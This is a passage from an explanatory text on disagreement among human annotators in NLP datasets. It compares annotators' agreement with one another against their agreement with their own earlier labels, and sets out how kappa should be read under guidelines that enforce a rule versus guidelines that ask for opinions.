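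All of these methods are worthwhile only if the dissenting votes reflect considered judgement. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" rather than "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the different views cannot all hold. Its definition covers only plausible differences between people giving their best judgement, so it excludes accidental clicks. A model with one output per annotator, however, will learn careless labelling habits as faithfully as considered views.

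Repeated labels can help separate the two. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), 16 crowd workers labelled 50 items on each of four tasks and relabelled them two weeks later. For the offensiveness task, the researchers chose tweets from *Agreeing to Disagree* on which the original annotators had disagreed strongly.

| Task | Two people agreed | One person agreed with their earlier label |
|---|---|---|
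| Offensiveness | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |

If people had no lasting differences and each item left everyone equally unsure, two labels from one person would match as often as labels from two people. For offensiveness, two people disagreed 31.7% of the time, and one person disagreed with their own earlier answer 25.6% of the time, only about six points less. Most of the disagreement on these tweets was therefore the kind of inconsistency one person shows when labelling the same tweet twice.

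This is a serious problem for anyone who treats each dissenting vote as a perspective, but the evidence comes from a small group and deliberately difficult items. In MuDAS, annotators repeated their own labels on 93.4% of comments and agreed with one another on about 77%, so much more of their disagreement could reflect lasting differences. Inconsistency is also not always carelessness, since someone who finds a joke borderline may reasonably call it offensive one day and not another.

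*Consistency is Key* proposes using both kinds of agreement to diagnose a task. If annotators disagree with one another but are consistent over time, they probably hold different views. If they are also inconsistent over time, the items are ambiguous or the work is poor. The idea is sensible for a whole dataset, but an attempt to confirm it on single items failed. Two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their kappa was only 0.26 on offensiveness, and their classifications did not explain the agreement rates.

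Few projects collect the evidence needed to try. The same paper found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 publications in the main archive of language-technology research reported such repeat agreement. Projects that do repeat items often do so in the same session, when annotators may remember their answers.

### Enforcing a definition or asking for opinions

An annotator's opinion can be the wrong thing to record, even if it is sincere and stable. If a platform bans posts that call any nationality lazy, an annotator who finds such jokes harmless should still label them as violations, because two users who post the same joke deserve the same treatment. Here a dissenting vote is a mistake about the rule, and a majority vote is a reasonable way to remove it.

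Röttger and colleagues call guidelines prescriptive if they ask annotators to apply a set rule, and descriptive if they invite annotators' own opinions. If the question is "Does this post break rule 4?", whoever wrote the rule could in principle answer it. When annotators are asked "Do you find this post demeaning?", each may have a different answer, and the majority label records only the most common answer among the people asked.

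A low kappa therefore means different things under each, provided that rare labels are not the cause.

| | Guidelines enforce a definition | Guidelines ask for opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Low kappa, annotators consistent over time | They read the rules differently, so the rules or the training need work | They hold different views, which is a finding |
| Low kappa, annotators inconsistent over time | The rules don't settle these items, or the work is careless | Opinions are unsettled, or the work is careless |
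| High kappa | People can apply the rules, which may still be bad rules | These people share a view, which others may not |

Röttger and colleagues asked annotators for their personal feelings and got a kappa of 0.20, which is acceptable because it measures how much those people differed. The same figure would be a failure for a team enforcing a content policy. Many datasets fall between the two, because their annotators were given a sentence or two of definition but weren't told whether to set their own views aside. A low kappa from such a project is very hard to interpret, because nobody can tell which question each annotator was answering.

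When guidelines enforce a definition, the judgement that counts is that of whoever writes the definition, rather than the annotators'. This can work in a minority's favour. In the example of 100 comments, the one member of the group lost every vote. If that person had helped to write guidelines that explained what makes the ten comments demeaning, the other four annotators could have recognised it too, and all ten might have been labelled "biased".
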